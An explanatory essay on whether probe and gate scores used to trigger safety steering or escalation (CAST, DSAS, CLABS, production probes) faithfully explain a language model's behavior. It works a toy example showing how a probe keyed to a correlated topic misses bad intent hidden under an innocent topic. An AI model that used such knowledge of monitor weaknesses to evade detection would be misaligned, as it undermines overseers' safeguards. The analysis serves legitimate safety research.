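# Do the detector scores that trigger interventions explain a language model's behavior?

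## What a trigger score is and what it could explain

A trigger score is a number that a small detector assigns to a token as a language model reads or writes it. Some safety methods use these scores to decide at each token whether to intervene. When the score for toxicity or a dangerous request crosses a threshold, the method alters the model's internal computation, or stops the reply and sends the conversation to a slower check.

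The scores take little compute and are easy to display. Developers often shade each word of a reply by its score and present the picture as showing where the model was about to misbehave and why. The method can work even if the picture doesn't support that reading. A detector may fire at the right moments, and the intervention may prevent real harm, while the score tracks something that only tends to accompany the behavior.

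### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each of the model's layers produces one vector for every token position, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. These vectors are the model's activations.

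Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the step for a single layer in a formula that comes down to this:

new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

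Attention brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, works on each position separately. When a model generates text, attention reaches backward only, so the vector at a given position reflects that token and everything before it. A dark patch on the word "then" shows that the score was high at that point, but earlier words may have raised it. Finding out which ones did takes a separate experiment.

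A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. To build one, a researcher gathers labeled examples, say toxic and harmless comments, runs them through the model, saves the vectors from one layer, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

score = w·h + b

comes out high for the toxic comments and low for the harmless ones. The product w·h multiplies each coordinate of the activations h by its weight and adds up the results. Seen geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h extends along it. A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes the score s into the range from 0 to 1: a score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 3 becomes about 0.95. Some researchers skip the fitting. They average the activations of the toxic examples, average those of the harmless ones, and take the difference between the two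 averages as w.

The labels usually apply to whole texts, but the colored picture requires a number for each token, and developers handle this mismatch in various ways. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one averages w·h over all the tokens of a prompt, while others keep only the highest-scoring token or short window of tokens. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) presents a probe that scores every token of a reply for safety, although the available training labels typically cover only the reply as a whole. Nobody marked the dangerous words for this probe. Its training rule gives extra weight to the tokens that already score high, which partly explains the sharp edges of its dark patches.

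### From a score to an intervention

A gate is the rule that turns a score into an action. One possible action is steering, which means changing a model's behavior by editing its activations while it runs. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, give a formula that covers most gated steering:

h ← h + α·g(h)·v

Here v is the steering direction, commonly the average activations for wanted behavior minus the average for unwanted behavior. The number α sets the strength, and g(h) is the gate, which lies between 0 and 1. A method called CAST uses an on/off gate that compares the activations with a stored direction and returns 0 or 1. Another method, DSAS, uses a probe's output as a continuous gate, so a token with an output of 0.5 is steered at half strength. The detection and steering directions can be different vectors, so a token's score along the detection direction is not enough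 to predict the effect of adding the steering direction.

Other gates leave the activations unchanged and start a further safeguard when the score passes the threshold. Google DeepMind has put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a production system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The main attraction of these probes is that they add little computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway.

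### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people tend to confuse. An explanation of a model's output is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the output. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

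They also invent a colored-text system to show that an explanation can look sensible without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model answers correctly and random punctuation marks when it answers wrongly. Users who see the highlights make better decisions, because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is correct. Yet the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment of the explanation.

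Readers can make the same mistake with colored trigger scores. When the slurs in a comment turn dark, the reader agrees, but the reader already knew which words were slurs. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input mattered and testing those claims, for instance by erasing the supposedly important words and checking whether the output changes. They do not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere, and they ask for a graded judgment of how faithful a method is for a particular task and kind of input.

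Before judging whether a trigger score is faithful, we need to specify what it should be faithful to. The score comes from a detector that runs alongside the computation that produces the model's next token. An account that is perfectly faithful to the detector may therefore explain the model poorly.

### Four claims and the tests that bear on them

Suppose a reply turns dark halfway through and a gate steps in. Someone who points at the dark patch may be claiming any of four things:

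- Claim 1: the score explains why the gate fired.
- Claim 2: the score shows what the model's activations contain at that point.
- Claim 3: the score shows what the model would have done next.
- Claim 4: the score identifies what causes the model to do so.

The gate's rule explains why it fired. With a linear probe, the score is a sum with one term for each coordinate, the weight times the activation, so the terms show exactly which coordinates pushed the sum over the threshold and which held it back. The score is therefore faithful by construction on claim 1. Attributing the score to particular words is harder, because every activation mixes information from many of them. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes or replaces some of the input tokens, runs everything again, and measures the change in the detector's score and, separately, the change in the model's behavior. The change in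 the score helps explain the gate, but only the change in behavior is evidence about claim 4.

Claim 2 requires held-out detection, which means applying the probe to labeled examples that were not used to train it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A high AUROC can mislead because a sufficiently flexible classifier finds patterns in almost anything. A randomization check therefore repeats the analysis with random labels, random model weights or randomly chosen tokens. If the random version does about as well as the real one, the score is not evidence about the model. For random labels, Barez and colleagues give the standard measure, selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. The probe may also detect something that regularly accompanies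 the property instead of the property itself. Counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the factor being tested, address this problem.

A probe that passes these tests shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place this kind of evidence on the lowest of three rungs, association, below intervention and counterfactual. In their running example, activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

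A working gate removes evidence needed to test claim 3, because the model never writes the reply that would have followed without the intervention. The experimenter can recover this evidence with a gate-off continuation, which means returning to the exact point where the gate fired, disabling the intervention and letting the model continue. Generation involves random draws, so a single continuation is weak evidence. Studies of step-by-step reasoning already sample many continuations. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the effect of one sentence on the final answer by comparing 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 without it. *Thought Branches* (2025) similarly resamples from a chosen sentence onward to obtain a distribution of outcomes. For a gate, this procedure gives a rate, such as 70 bad endings in 100, which can be interpreted only by comparing it with the rate at positions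 where the score stayed low.

Some developers also use such rates to label training data. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the developers of the detector Qwen3Guard-Stream generate several continuations from each token and use the share that are unsafe to help label that token. This takes a lot of computation, which is one reason other probes are trained on labels for whole replies. Joshi and colleagues classify whether an output would have been harmful without the intervention as a counterfactual question, on the top rung of the causal ladder, where the answer depends on what is held fixed. Repeated sampling can estimate how often replies from a given point turn out harmful, but it can't establish how a particular reply would have ended unless the random draws are also kept the same.

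A good forecast can still rest on something that plays no part in producing the behavior, so claim 4 needs experiments that change the model's inner state. In a removal test the experimenter deletes what the detector reads and watches the behavior. For a linear probe the deletion is a projection:

h − (h·w/‖w‖²)·w

The result has no component along w and is otherwise unchanged. If the behavior stops, it apparently depended on what the probe reads. If the behavior persists, the outcome is less informative than it looks because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model can hold the same information in several places. In an addition test, the experimenter adds or subtracts the detector's direction in the activations to see whether this is enough to make the behavior appear or disappear.

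Success in an addition test shows that adding the vector can change the behavior. The same behavior may also arise in other ways, and the added vector may change several things at once. A direction that is good for detection may still be poor for control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and Ettorre (2026) found that a direction with perfect detection was about 83 degrees from the one that produces a refusal.

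Writers on the subject easily move from one of these claims to another. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely by convention, so it is a better measure of loose wording than of wrong results.

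### An example in two coordinates

Removal and addition tests also have a weakness, which can be shown with an invented model whose activations have just two coordinates, topic and intent. Topic is high when the text concerns weapons. The model misbehaves if intent is above 0 and behaves well otherwise. Topic has no influence on the behavior.

A researcher who knows none of this has two training examples, a bad one at (3, 1) and a good one at (−3, −1). In these data, talk of weapons and bad intent always come together. The difference between the two examples is (6, 2), which at length 1 becomes the direction (3, 1)/√10, or about (0.95, 0.32). The midpoint between the examples is zero, so the probe needs no constant, and

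score = (3 × topic + intent)/√10

The bad example scores +3.16 and the good one −3.16. With the threshold at 0, detection is perfect.

The researcher then runs the causal tests. Subtracting 4 units of the direction from (3, 1) gives about (−0.79, −0.26), which puts intent below 0, and the misbehavior stops. Adding 4 units to the good example gives about (0.79, 0.26), and the misbehavior appears. Projecting the direction out of (3, 1) leaves (0, 0), and the misbehavior stops. The detector makes no errors and passes the removal test and the addition test in both directions. These results seem to justify the claim that the score shows what makes the model misbehave.

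Two further inputs make the score's meaning unclear because their topic and intent don't match. One combines a weapons topic with harmless intent, as a history lesson might, and the other hides bad intent under an innocent topic.

| Activations (topic, intent) | Score | Gate at threshold 0 | Behavior with the gate off | After projecting the direction out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | +3.16 | fires | misbehaves | (0, 0), harmless |
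| (−3, −1) | −3.16 | stays off | harmless | (0, 0), harmless |
| (3, −1) | +2.53 | fires | harmless | (0.6, −1.8), harmless |
| (−3, 1) | −2.53 | stays off | misbehaves | (−0.6, 1.8), misbehaves |

On (3, −1) the gate fires although there is no misbehavior, as a continuation with the gate off would have shown. On (−3, 1) the model misbehaves and the gate doesn't fire. Forcing the projection on that input makes things worse, raising intent from 1 to 1.8. Over all four inputs, the AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.75, and the threshold at 0 classifies only two of the four correctly.

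The gate depends only on intent, but 90 percent of the score on (3, 1) comes from topic, which contributes 9/√10 compared with 1/√10 from intent. The removal test still passed because (3, 1) lies exactly on the probe's direction, so projecting that direction out deleted the whole vector, including intent. Removing only topic would have left (0, 1), where the model still misbehaves, while removing only intent would have left (3, 0), where it doesn't. Subtracting the probe's direction worked because it lowers intent, but only by 0.32 per unit. The researcher therefore needed 3.16 units to bring intent to 0, which lowered topic as well, whereas subtracting a direction of pure intent would have taken one unit.

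So even causal tests can pass when two factors vary together in the test data. Counterfactual pairs separate the factors by changing one while holding the other fixed. With topic held at 3, flipping intent from 1 to −1 changes the behavior completely but moves the score only from 3.16 to 2.53. Flipping topic from 3 to −3 with intent held at 1 moves the score from 3.16 to −2.53 but does not change the behavior.

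Better fitting would not fix the probe, even though intent alone separates the two training examples. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that even when the true factor alone gives perfect accuracy, a classifier fitted to maximize the margin between the classes will also use a correlated factor if that factor separates the examples nearest the boundary. In the two-coordinate case, a boundary based on intent alone passes at a distance of 1 from each training example and the slanted boundary at a distance of 3.16, so maximizing the margin favors the slanted one. The paper's example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession without using gender. A probe for gender, fitted to data in which gender and profession are correlated, comes out slanted, and projecting out its direction flips the profession coordinate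 for some people. The classifier's answers change, so a researcher running a removal test would wrongly infer that the classifier had relied on gender. In experiments on real and synthetic text data, removal did more damage to the classifier's performance on its own task as the correlation grew, until the classifier was guessing.

Making the data more varied helps more than making the probe more sophisticated. Across all four inputs in the table, the bad ones average (0, 1) and the good ones average (0, −1). The difference, (0, 2), reflects only intent because topic averages out. Developers of working detectors have also had to separate topic from intent. Harmful prompts about hacking closely resemble legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems, so Kramár and colleagues include such requests in training and testing. SingProbe's developers generate harmful prompts together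 with harmless counterparts that share their vocabulary. Such pairs separate only the factors that someone thought to separate. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, none labeled topic or intent, so an experimenter has to guess which factors that accompany the behavior might be affecting the probe's score before building pairs to test for them.

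## A toxicity gate said to show which tokens need steering

Some developers of gated steering offer their trigger scores as an explanation of where a model needs correcting. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) describe DSAS, a method from Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona that steers a language model away from toxic text and sets the steering strength separately at each token. In the abstract, they credit DSAS with "pinpointing which tokens require steering and by how much". A token's score shows how strongly DSAS steered there, but whether the token required steering depends on what the model would have written without steering (claim 3).

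### CAST, an earlier gate that decides once per prompt

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST, a gate that turns steering on or off, because steering without a gate affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When they added a refusal vector to every request in Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, refusals rose from 19 to 98 percent of harmful requests, but also from 1 to 92 percent of harmless ones.

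CAST uses a second vector, the condition vector c, to decide whether to add the first. To find c, Lee and colleagues ran 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones through the model and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. They took as c the first principal component, which is the direction along which these averages vary most. For a new prompt, CAST projects the activations h onto c and measures the cosine similarity between h and its projection:

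gate = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, otherwise 0

An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of the comparison. For Hermes 2 Pro, it picked layer 7 and a gate that fires when the similarity is *below* 0.048, so prompts counted as harmful when they were less similar to the "harmful" vector. Anyone shown the similarity as a harmfulness score would have read it backward, even though the gate worked well. With it, the model refused 83 percent of harmful requests and 2.4 percent of harmless ones.

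CAST checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition is met, CAST adds the refusal vector at every later step. The score can help explain why a whole reply was steered, but it can't show which words in that reply needed steering.

### From sentence averages to single tokens

DSAS replaces the switch with a continuous gate g, which it computes for each token at each steered layer:

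new activation = (1 − g) × old activation + g × steered activation

Here g = σ(w·h + b), and each layer has its own classifier. The steered activation can come from any existing steering method. The simplest that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a fixed vector v multiplied by a global strength λ. With CAA, the formula reduces to the usual one for gated steering, with λ in place of α.

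The developers trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text with toxicity ratings. At each layer, they averaged the activations over a sentence's tokens to get one vector per sentence. These vectors have a thousand or more coordinates, so a classifier trained on only 64 of them could separate the two groups by chance patterns. The developers therefore reduced each vector to five principal components before training. When the model generates text, DSAS applies these classifiers to the activations of single tokens.

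The developers averaged because they had no labels for individual tokens and a sentence may start harmlessly and turn toxic later. They call the average a more stable signal, "although not optimal". Before the sigmoid, a linear classifier's score for the average of a sentence's tokens equals the average of its scores for the individual tokens, so the training data constrain only the sentence's average score.

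Suppose one four-token sentence has raw token scores of 6, 0, 0 and 0, and another has a score of 1.5 for every token. Both average 1.5, so the classifier assigns each sentence a probability of 0.82. In a colored display, the first would have one token near 1 and three at 0.5, while the second would be 0.82 throughout. Training doesn't favor either pattern. Because all sentences share the same weights, words that recur in toxic sentences and rarely appear elsewhere will tend to score high. So will anything else that sets those 32 sentences apart, such as subject matter or style.

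The activations of single tokens also spread more widely than sentence averages. The developers found that DSAS works better with λ above 1, even when combined with LinEAS, a steering method in which λ = 1 should already move activations all the way to the target. To find out why, they compared training tokens that scored above 0.75 with those that scored below 0.25. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activations of these two groups were 2.84 times as far apart as the averages for the source and target sentences. This helps explain why a stronger setting works better, but it can't confirm that the high-scoring tokens were the toxic ones, because the developers selected them using the classifier's own scores.

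### Less toxicity at a similar cost

As a filter, DSAS performs well. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic replies and scored the replies with a separate toxicity classifier. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which is lower when the model gives ordinary text a higher probability, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. For each method they chose the setting with the least toxicity that kept perplexity within 5 percent of the original model's and MMLU within 3 percent. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

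| Method | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 13.65 | 60.83 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.28 | 59.09 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 14.27 | 60.02 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 14.16 | 59.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 13.95 | 59.19 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 14.32 | 59.49 |

Adding DSAS to CAA cut the remaining toxicity by more than a third, with almost the same loss in the model's other abilities. Fereidouni and colleagues also found that both DSAS and CAST gave a better trade-off than steering everywhere. On Gemma 3 4B, toxicity fell from 6.52 percent to 3.52 percent with DSAS and 3.70 percent with CAST. On Qwen 3 1.7B, it fell from 6.42 percent to 4.06 percent with DSAS and 3.56 percent with CAST, so DSAS's graded gate was not consistently better than CAST's on/off gate.

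A gate can produce such gains without picking out the right words. Perplexity and MMLU measure the damage to ordinary text, so a gate that gave every token of a toxic text the same high score and every token of an ordinary text the same low score would also limit that damage. The developers' analysis of selective activation is as consistent with a gate like this as with their own interpretation, because its results are averages over sentences. They ran 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences not used in training through Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On average, the gate was stronger for the toxic sentences, and the activations of the non-toxic sentences stayed closer to their unsteered values.

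The developers also trained the gate on increasingly noisy activations. With enough noise, its output settled around 0.5, and DSAS behaved like ungated CAA at half strength. So the gate's information contributes to the result, but the experiment doesn't separate information about the whole text from information about individual words. To separate them, the developers could have compared DSAS with a version that spreads the same total strength evenly over each text.

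### What the colors record

DSAS has a stronger case on claim 1 than most explanation methods. At any one layer, the score is the fraction of the steering step that DSAS applies, so the explanation involves no approximation. If a harmless paragraph gets high scores, an engineer knows that DSAS changed the model's computation there and can look for the fault in the gate. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues contrast this with AlphaSteer, a competing method whose steering results from three interdependent estimates and is much harder to inspect.

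The published pictures are less exact because they color each token by its average score over the layers. A token with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 at two layers looks the same as one with 0.5 at both, although the steering vectors at the two layers may differ in length and effect. With LinEAS, the size of the full steering step also depends on the token's own activations, so two tokens with the same score at one layer can change by different amounts.

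The best-known picture substitutes bananas for toxic content. The developers trained the gate on 32 sentences about bananas and 32 controls with a similar structure. For example, one control gives the scientific name of the domestic cat instead of the banana plant. These nearly matched pairs are a better design than the toxicity data. Steering ran only at layers where the classifier was more than 75 percent accurate, but the formula printed with the picture averages over all layers. Taken literally, the formula would include scores that never affected the output.

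In one example, the text is about a monkey that loves eating. The unsteered model continues with bananas, and a version using DSAS continues with cheese. The developers report high scores on the prompt and at places where the model could have written about bananas, and they take this as confirmation that DSAS detects and counteracts the concept. The unsteered continuation supports this for the first word. After that the two texts diverge, and the figure doesn't show how the model would have continued with the gate off from the later positions, where the steered text is already about pieces of cheese.

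Steering also affects the scores. The model produced the colored text at λ = 2, so each layer's classifier received activations already changed by steering at earlier layers and, through attention, at earlier tokens. A high score may therefore partly reflect the steering. The developers also trained a version of the gate while steering was running. It did about as well, so they conclude that the mismatch between training and use has little practical effect. They base this on the trade-off between toxicity and ability, which doesn't show how far steering shifts the colors.

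Another set of pictures avoids this problem by scoring text from the unsteered model. Wikipedia passages get low scores, and in toxic prompts and their completions, the developers judge that the high scores fall on the toxic parts. They judge this by eye, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as a test of faithfulness. The two groups of text also differ in much more than toxicity. The harmless texts include an account of an Italian castle, and the toxic ones include a request to rewrite the title of a pornographic video.

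### Scores against human marks

In a more demanding test in the July 2026 revision, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied the gate, still trained only on whole sentences, to online comments in which people had highlighted the toxic words. Within toxic comments, the gate ranked highlighted tokens above the others with an AUROC of 0.70 in both Qwen models and 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B. Its average precision, which is higher when a comment's highlighted tokens are ranked first, was between 0.40 and 0.47, compared with about 0.13 for a random ranking.

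The developers describe this as "preferential rather than exact localization", a more careful claim than the abstract's "pinpointing". It is evidence that some information about individual words survives the averaging, and the gate had to transfer to a new dataset, which is difficult. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) trained the language model BERT on marked words from other social media posts and tested it on these comments. Its F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted text that is correct with the share of toxic text found, was 25.7, compared with 64.4 when it was trained on the same kind of comments.

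However, Schouten and colleagues also found that simple word lists recover many of the human marks. One existing list scored an F1 of 46.1, and a list built from marked training comments reached 59.8. A word list uses no activations, so agreement with human marks doesn't show that a score reflects anything specific to the model. The F1 figures can't be compared directly with the gate's AUROC, and the DSAS paper doesn't report how a word list would do on its measures.

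The human marks are an imperfect standard too. Annotators agreed only moderately, with a lowest kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.55, and a fifth of the test comments have no marked words. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021) point out in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* that toxicity sometimes lies in a whole expression whose words are harmless individually. "Go back where you came from" is an example. The activations at "go" can't reflect the words that follow it, so a gate may not score high until most of the phrase has appeared.

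The activations at one token determine the probabilities for the next, so to stop a model from writing a slur, a gate has to steer at the token before it or earlier. Steering at the slur itself can only affect what follows. A map that matched the human marks perfectly could therefore still miss the tokens that most "require" steering.

A detector trained on sentence labels can still locate toxic words well. *MUTEX* (2026), a study of toxic language in Urdu, includes a method that finds toxic words from sentence labels alone. It reached an F1 of 53.8 percent, 6.2 points below methods trained on marked words. That method has to select a few words from each sentence and classify the sentence from those alone, whereas DSAS has no such requirement. The developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream avoided the problem by labeling individual tokens.

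The developers tested the gate's calibration on 600 new comments, half of them toxic, using sentence averages as in training. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies to within 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on average. About 80 percent of comments that score 0.8 are therefore toxic, but the test doesn't show that a single token's score can be read as a probability in the same way. The developers add that DSAS doesn't need calibrated scores, since the gate only has to put tokens in roughly the right order and λ sets the overall strength.

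### Steering can work without accurate localization

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues give the clearest example themselves. They applied DSAS to an image generator and trained it to blur pictures of six kinds of object, including bananas, and leave others sharp. As with text, they trained the gate on averages over positions and then applied it at each position. The gate mostly blurred the right pictures, but they concede that it typically failed to locate the object precisely and blurred a wider area. Its scores peaked over the banana but were also well above normal elsewhere in the picture. A concept may spread across positions differently in text than in images, but the experiment shows that a gate of this design can pick the right inputs without accurately scoring the positions within them.

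In other settings too, successful steering is weak evidence that a method has found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied inference-time intervention, another steering method that DSAS can modulate. It uses probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and steers them toward truthful answers. With the standard steering vectors, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was located there. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had likewise found that the results of a method for locating facts in a model were unrelated to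 how well edits at those locations worked.

These experiments tested locations in the network, while the claim about DSAS concerns locations in a text, so they don't refute it. But they do undermine the inference that if steering works at a location, the cause must be there. The DSAS paper partly accepts this when it says that the method's effectiveness does not depend on precise token attribution. By the same reasoning, that effectiveness is not evidence that the attribution is precise.

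Comparing the model's continuations from high-scoring and low-scoring tokens in the same text, with the gate off, would directly test whether the high-scoring tokens needed steering. Researchers could also steer only the low-scoring tokens, at the same total strength, and see whether toxicity falls as much. The developers report neither experiment, although *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) comes closer by holding the steering vector and strength fixed and varying only the rule that picks the tokens.

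## Gates compared when each may steer the same number of tokens

A gate can outperform another by steering better-chosen tokens or by steering more of them. To separate these effects, *Right Token, Right Time*, a study from the investment company Vanguard and the University of Toronto, gives every gate the same budget p, the fraction of generated tokens it may steer. The gate in the usual formula for gated steering becomes a switch m, which is 1 at a steered token and 0 elsewhere. For each model and target, every gate uses the same direction v, strength α and layer, so the gates differ only in which tokens they steer.

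One gate sets m by flipping a weighted coin at each token, ignoring the text. It tests whether the choice of tokens matters. If steering had the same effect at every token, any choice of the same number of tokens would give the same result on average. If a gate does no better than the coin flip, its score holds no useful information about where to steer, even if the token colors look sensible.

Choosing tokens at random can be hard to beat. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, an earlier paper from the same group, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered a random half of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and got more than 95 percent of the toxicity reduction that came from steering every token. The paper recommends random selection as a control "against which any selective method should be evaluated".

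Gates with the same nominal setting can steer different shares of tokens, so the comparison has to match the shares they actually steer. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried a rule that flips one coin per text and, if it comes up heads, steers a block of 32 tokens at the start. At a nominal setting of 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B, the block rule steered 13 percent of the tokens and lowered the toxicity score by 0.105, while the token-by-token coin flip steered 49 percent and lowered it by 0.237. At settings where both steered about 28 percent, the block rule lowered the score slightly more, by 0.230 compared with 0.193.

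*Right Token, Right Time* set each gate's threshold on held-out prompts with steering switched on, because steering one token changes the scores of later ones. On the test prompts, every gate's actual steering rate stayed within 0.04 of its budget.

### How the gates choose tokens

The steering direction v comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features, many of which people can name. The researchers took the ten features whose average activation rose most from neutral texts to texts with the target property, such as toxicity or fear, then added up their directions and scaled the sum to length 1. The score also uses v. With u = v when steering toward the property and u = −v when steering away from it, a high h·u means that a token is already well aligned with the goal.

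Two gates use entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. One fires when entropy is high and the other when it has risen since the previous token. Both come from a larger method that also uses a learned scoring model and a search over several replies, so their results here are weak evidence of how well that method performs. Another gate fires where the SAE reproduces the activations accurately.

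Some existing systems steer whenever SAE toxicity features become active. The study has no separate gate for such triggers because it treats them as equivalent to its own gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), once their threshold fits the budget. The match is loose, since CFP measures the projection onto one combined direction and a trigger reads the activations of individual features. CFP steers the tokens least aligned with the target:

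m = 1 if h·u ≤ τ, otherwise 0

Here τ is the threshold that spends the budget. Because CFP considers only the current token, a brief dip in an otherwise well-aligned passage looks the same as the middle of a long drift. The second new gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory. It first converts h·u into a standardized alignment ŝ, measured in standard deviations from its usual value, and then computes for each token t:

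- the current error, e_t = s* − ŝ_t, where s* is the desired alignment
- a decaying average of errors, ē_t = (1 − β)·ē_{t−1} + β·e_t, starting from 0
- the probability of steering, p_t = p₀ + κ_p·e_t + κ_i·ē_t, cut off at 0 and 1

The gate then steers the token with probability p_t. The researchers set s* = 0.75, κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2, and adjusted p₀ to meet the budget. This value of β gives a memory of roughly five tokens. The following run uses these settings with invented alignments and p₀ = −0.4, which would steer half the tokens if alignment stayed at 0.

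| Token | Alignment ŝ | Error e | Average error ē | Probability of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

For token 2, the average is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.35, and the probability is −0.4 + 1.15 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.82. Tokens 1 and 5 have the same alignment, so CFP would treat them alike at any threshold. CLABS gives token 5 a higher probability because the tokens before it fell short.

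The memory has a modest influence at these settings. A constant error eventually counts 1.2 times its size, while an error that alternates between positive and negative counts about 1.02 times. In actual use, each push also changes the alignment of later tokens, which creates a feedback loop. The paper proves that the average error in a simplified linear model of this loop settles to a steady value when κ_p and κ_i are within a certain range. The proof doesn't predict which gate will steer best.

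### Two to three times the effect at small budgets

The researchers tested the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with three targets: less toxic continuations of toxic prompts, and more fearful or sadder continuations of neutral ones. Budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and separate classifiers scored the continuations.

CFP and CLABS had the largest effect of any budgeted gate for both models and all three targets. At the smallest budgets, they moved the classifier's score two to three times as far as the coin flip or the entropy gates did, so uncertainty about the next token was a poor guide to where to steer. The gates' effects converged as the budget grew, because every gate was then steering nearly every token. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89 to 92 percent of the full effect on the two emotions.

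The researchers switched off parts of CLABS to measure what the memory contributes, readjusting p₀ each time so that half of Gemma's tokens were still steered. The constant-probability version in the first row is equivalent to the coin flip.

| Information used by the gate | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant probability) | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 9.8 |
| Average of errors only | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 9.0 |
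| Current error only | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 8.6 |

The full gate had twice the effect of the coin flip and damaged fluency less (unsteered text had a perplexity of 8.4). Most of the gain comes from the current error, which alone raises the reduction from 0.12 to 0.21. Adding the memory raises it by another 0.03, not much more than the variation between the three runs, so the evidence that the memory helps is weaker.

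Gates that steer the same number of tokens can still differ in how far they move them, because the researchers limited the projection onto v to between 0 and 40 after each push. In the toxicity task on Gemma, v points toward toxic text and α is −35. A token with a projection of 38 drops to 3, a move of 35. A token with a projection of 6 would drop to −29, but the limit stops it at 0, so it moves only 6. CFP selects tokens like the first one, while the coin flip selects both kinds. Part of CFP's advantage may therefore come from larger pushes. Comparing the gates at equal total movement could test this.

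A similar doubt applies to the tests of general ability. On everyday instructions, with the toxicity direction and a nominal budget of one half, steering raised Gemma's perplexity from 23.0 to 30.2 with the coin flip but only to 24.5 with CFP and 23.9 with CLABS. CFP and CLABS may have done less damage partly because they steered fewer tokens. The researchers set the thresholds on toxic prompts, and harmless instructions should trigger these two gates less often. The reported steering rates cover the toxicity and emotion prompts but not these instructions.

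### Gates trained to make steering succeed

Another way to choose where to steer is to train the gate on the outcome. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) adds (w·h + b)·d to the activations h at every layer and token, where d is a fixed steering direction. Training adjusts w and b to make sample replies that show the wanted behavior more likely, without labels for which tokens or texts need steering. The strength w·h + b can be negative, which pushes the activations backward along d.

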